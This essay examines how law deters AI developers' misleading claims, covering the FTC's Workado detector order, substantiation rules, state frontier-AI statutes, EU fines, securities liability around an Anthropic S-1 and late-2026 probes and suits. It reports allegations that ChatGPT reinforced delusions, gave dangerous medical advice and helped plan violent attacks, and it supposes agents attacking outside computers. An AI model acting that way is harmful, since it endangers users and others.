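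The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes how Workado used a score from one kind of text to claim that its AI-text detector worked on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. According to the complaint, the model had learned to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers submitted marketing content.

A test on just 20 texts could have exposed a gap this large. If the detector had been right 98% of the time, the chance of it getting 11 or fewer of them right would have been less than one in a billion.

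The FTC's announcement describes the 53% as accuracy on general-purpose content, but its analysis describes it as accuracy on AI-generated text alone. Either figure contradicts the advertised 98%, but only the first supports the statement by the FTC's head of consumer protection that the product "did no better than a coin toss". A detector that caught 53% of AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged only 1% of human ones would be much better than a coin toss.

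Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The commissioners voted 3–0 to accept the settlement, and approved the final order by the same margin on August 28, 2025, a date given in Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Under the order, Workado:

- may not make a claim about how well its detectors work unless the claim is not misleading and the company already has competent and reliable evidence for it;
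- must keep that evidence, and post a description of it online within a day of making the claim;
- must email eligible customers about the settlement;
- must report to the FTC on its compliance after one year and for three years after that.

The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions, and each violation can cost up to $53,088. But the published terms include no payment for the original claim. Workado faced legal costs, an embarrassing email and perhaps some lost sales, so the case deters a second false claim much more strongly than a first one.

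### Evidence before the claim

The deterrence condition works only on developers that know or suspect their claims are false. A developer that never measured its overclaiming rate can publish "at most 5%" without suspecting that the figure is false. US advertising law addresses this by prohibiting objective claims made without evidence.

Under the FTC's policy statement (1984), an advertiser must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it. An advertiser that claims a particular level of support, as in "tests prove", must have at least that much. Otherwise, the evidence required depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable.

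Timing matters for the same reason it does in registration. Favorable results from a test conducted after the ad appears do not undo the violation, although the FTC may consider them when deciding whether to bring a case or how broad an order to seek.

This rule makes poorly supported claims easier to penalize because the FTC can demand the developer's evidence and show that it was inadequate when the claim appeared. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a model's true rate is above 5%, which might take hundreds of runs. If the developer ran no test, the demand would almost certainly expose the violation.

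The rule also covers what an ad implies, as long as the interpretation is reasonable. A phrase such as "up to 30% faster" may therefore need evidence about the speed customers will typically get. But the rule applies only to statements that make an objective claim, so a developer can still avoid it by praising its model in general terms.

### Laws against misleading statements about AI risk

Three US states have passed laws specifically for developers of the most advanced models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The laws share most of their wording (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025; Public.law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). All three ban developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage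 that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

| Law | Statements covered | Who can enforce it | Maximum fine |
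|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Statements about catastrophic risk and its management; for large developers, also about following their safety frameworks | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | The same | State attorney general | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | State attorney general | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
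| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Information that a provider supplies to the Commission | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The New York figures come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), which also rules out private lawsuits under the act. In all three states, only large developers face these fines, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers smaller developers too.

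The state laws do not cover most of the claims in a system card. They define a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A false benchmark score or overclaiming rate would seldom count as a statement about such a risk. The laws also define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so they do not cover a capable model trained with fewer.

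All three states exempt a developer's statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that amendments added this exception to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million. Like a second test, the exception protects honest developers from penalties for bad luck. But it also makes judgments such as "the risk is low" hard to challenge, because a developer can usually give some reason for believing them. A decision rule registered in advance would weaken that defense. If a developer had named the result that would raise its risk rating, then got that result and published the old rating anyway, it would have trouble calling its statement reasonable.

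SB 53 does little to deter a deliberate falsehood if the fine is the only penalty. At the 11% chance of exposure in the earlier example, a $1 million fine deters only falsehoods that gain the company less than $110,000. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest the fine applies to, takes in $110,000 in about two hours. Even if exposure were certain, the fine would deter only falsehoods that gain less than $1 million. A prosecutor might count several false statements as separate violations, but only a large number of them would change this conclusion.

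The maximum European fine rises with a provider's turnover. At a turnover of €10 billion, it is €300 million, which would outweigh a gain of up to €33 million at the same chance of exposure. The Commission can also impose the same fines on providers that refuse it access to a model it wants to evaluate, which makes testing more likely. But this provision concerns what a provider tells the Commission, so a misleading sentence in a public system card would have to break another part of the act to incur a fine.

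The state laws also require certain content, which limits how vague developers can be. When a large developer releases a frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets and some other sensitive information, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing what it protects. They must also keep the full text for five years, so a court could later compare it with the published version.

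Illinois's law goes furthest of the three. It requires summaries to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims", and from 2028 large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and its fee cannot depend on what it finds. But none of the laws requires a developer to state what result would have changed its conclusion, so a summary can meet every requirement and still contain nothing that a test could contradict.

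New York has a better incentive for correcting errors, but it applies only to registration details such as a developer's owners, addresses and contacts. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026) sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day a developer fails to correct false information in its registration filing. Illinois has a similar rule. A larger daily penalty for known errors in system cards would encourage quick corrections, because the total would grow until the developer fixed the error.

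### Statements to investors

A developer that sells shares to the public becomes much more liable for what it tells investors. On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must submit to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before such a sale.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of a company's registered shares sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, unless they investigated with reasonable care.

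Damages depend on how much value the shares lost because of the false statement. Suppose a developer sells $20 billion in shares, which later lose 10% of their value because a safety claim is exposed as false. The buyers could seek up to $2 billion, or 2,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. At an 11% chance of exposure, the expected damages would outweigh a gain of up to $220 million. The chance may also be higher, because any buyer who lost money has a reason to investigate and need not wait for an attorney general.

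Anthropic's S-1 filing contains warnings that would be unusual for most companies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones.

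Securities law can encourage vagueness. A company can be sued for warning of too little, but a warning that something "could" happen is hard to prove false whether or not it happens. This is why registration statements contain long lists of possible risks. Several courts have limited this by holding that a company can mislead investors if it presents a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened. For instance, a developer whose agents had already attacked outside computers could mislead investors by writing only that its agents might do so.

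Opinions get more legal protection than statements of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about the basis for it that a reasonable investor would expect to know. By that standard, a developer that tells investors "we believe the risk is low" may have to disclose a serious internal disagreement or a test suggesting that the risk is not low.

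A filing can also reveal more than earlier disclosures did. In its amended S-1, for example, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Liability to investors may have encouraged the announcement, but METR had published its critical review only five days earlier, so the timing does not show whether the liability or the review mattered.

### Investigations and lawsuits in late 2026

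US authorities have begun to apply consumer protection law to the largest AI developers, but no court has decided whether the companies' safety claims were deceptive. In September 2026, the FTC confirmed to CBS News that it had opened an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies that summer. On October 14, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are legal orders to hand over evidence.

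*FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* (Curi, 2026) reports that each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* but declined to comment further. The agency could compare the marketing with the internal records to check whether the companies had evidence for their claims when they made them. The subpoenas don't show that either company broke the law.

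On the same day, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts, alleging that it misled consumers about the safety of ChatGPT. The states say ChatGPT has reinforced users' delusions, given dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks. OpenAI replied that "no system can be perfect" and that it has built protections such as parental controls and break reminders (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). In November, California's attorney general also sued the company over allegedly deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

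OpenAI's reply and the states' allegations can both be accurate. Anyone with an account can check whether the parental controls exist, but that check doesn't show whether OpenAI led consumers to expect more safety than it delivered. The courts will have to decide what a reasonable consumer took the company's words to mean. There would have been less to dispute if OpenAI's claim had included a failure rate.

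A company can pay far more under consumer law than under the new AI statutes. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. The Meta case concerned harm to children as well as what the company said, so it is only a rough guide to what a misleading statement about AI could cost.

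### Whether companies respond without legal pressure

Penalties would matter less if developers reliably acted on adverse findings from outside evaluators. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that they do. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 211 adverse findings about particular models or developers, 179 of which met the study's criteria for significant risk.

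The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company publicly linked to the finding. The researchers also found that 40 of the 211 findings had influenced government policy, but only one had led to binding action.

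The 86% may include findings that companies acted on, because a developer may fix a fault quietly or announce a fix without crediting the evaluator. Many of the findings also concerned hazards that no disclosure had denied, so the study doesn't measure how often developers correct false claims. Some developers do respond to criticism, as Anthropic did when it revised its risk reports after METR's reviews. But METR reviewed those reports at Anthropic's invitation, and an outsider who contradicts a claim uninvited may get no answer.

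An unannounced fix is better than none, but it leaves customers unable to tell whether a published claim still holds. A regulator or a large customer could require the developer to answer each adverse finding publicly within 30 days, by correcting the disclosure, announcing a fix or explaining what was wrong with the test. Outsiders could then check the answer by testing the repaired model or repeating the disputed test without the alleged flaw.
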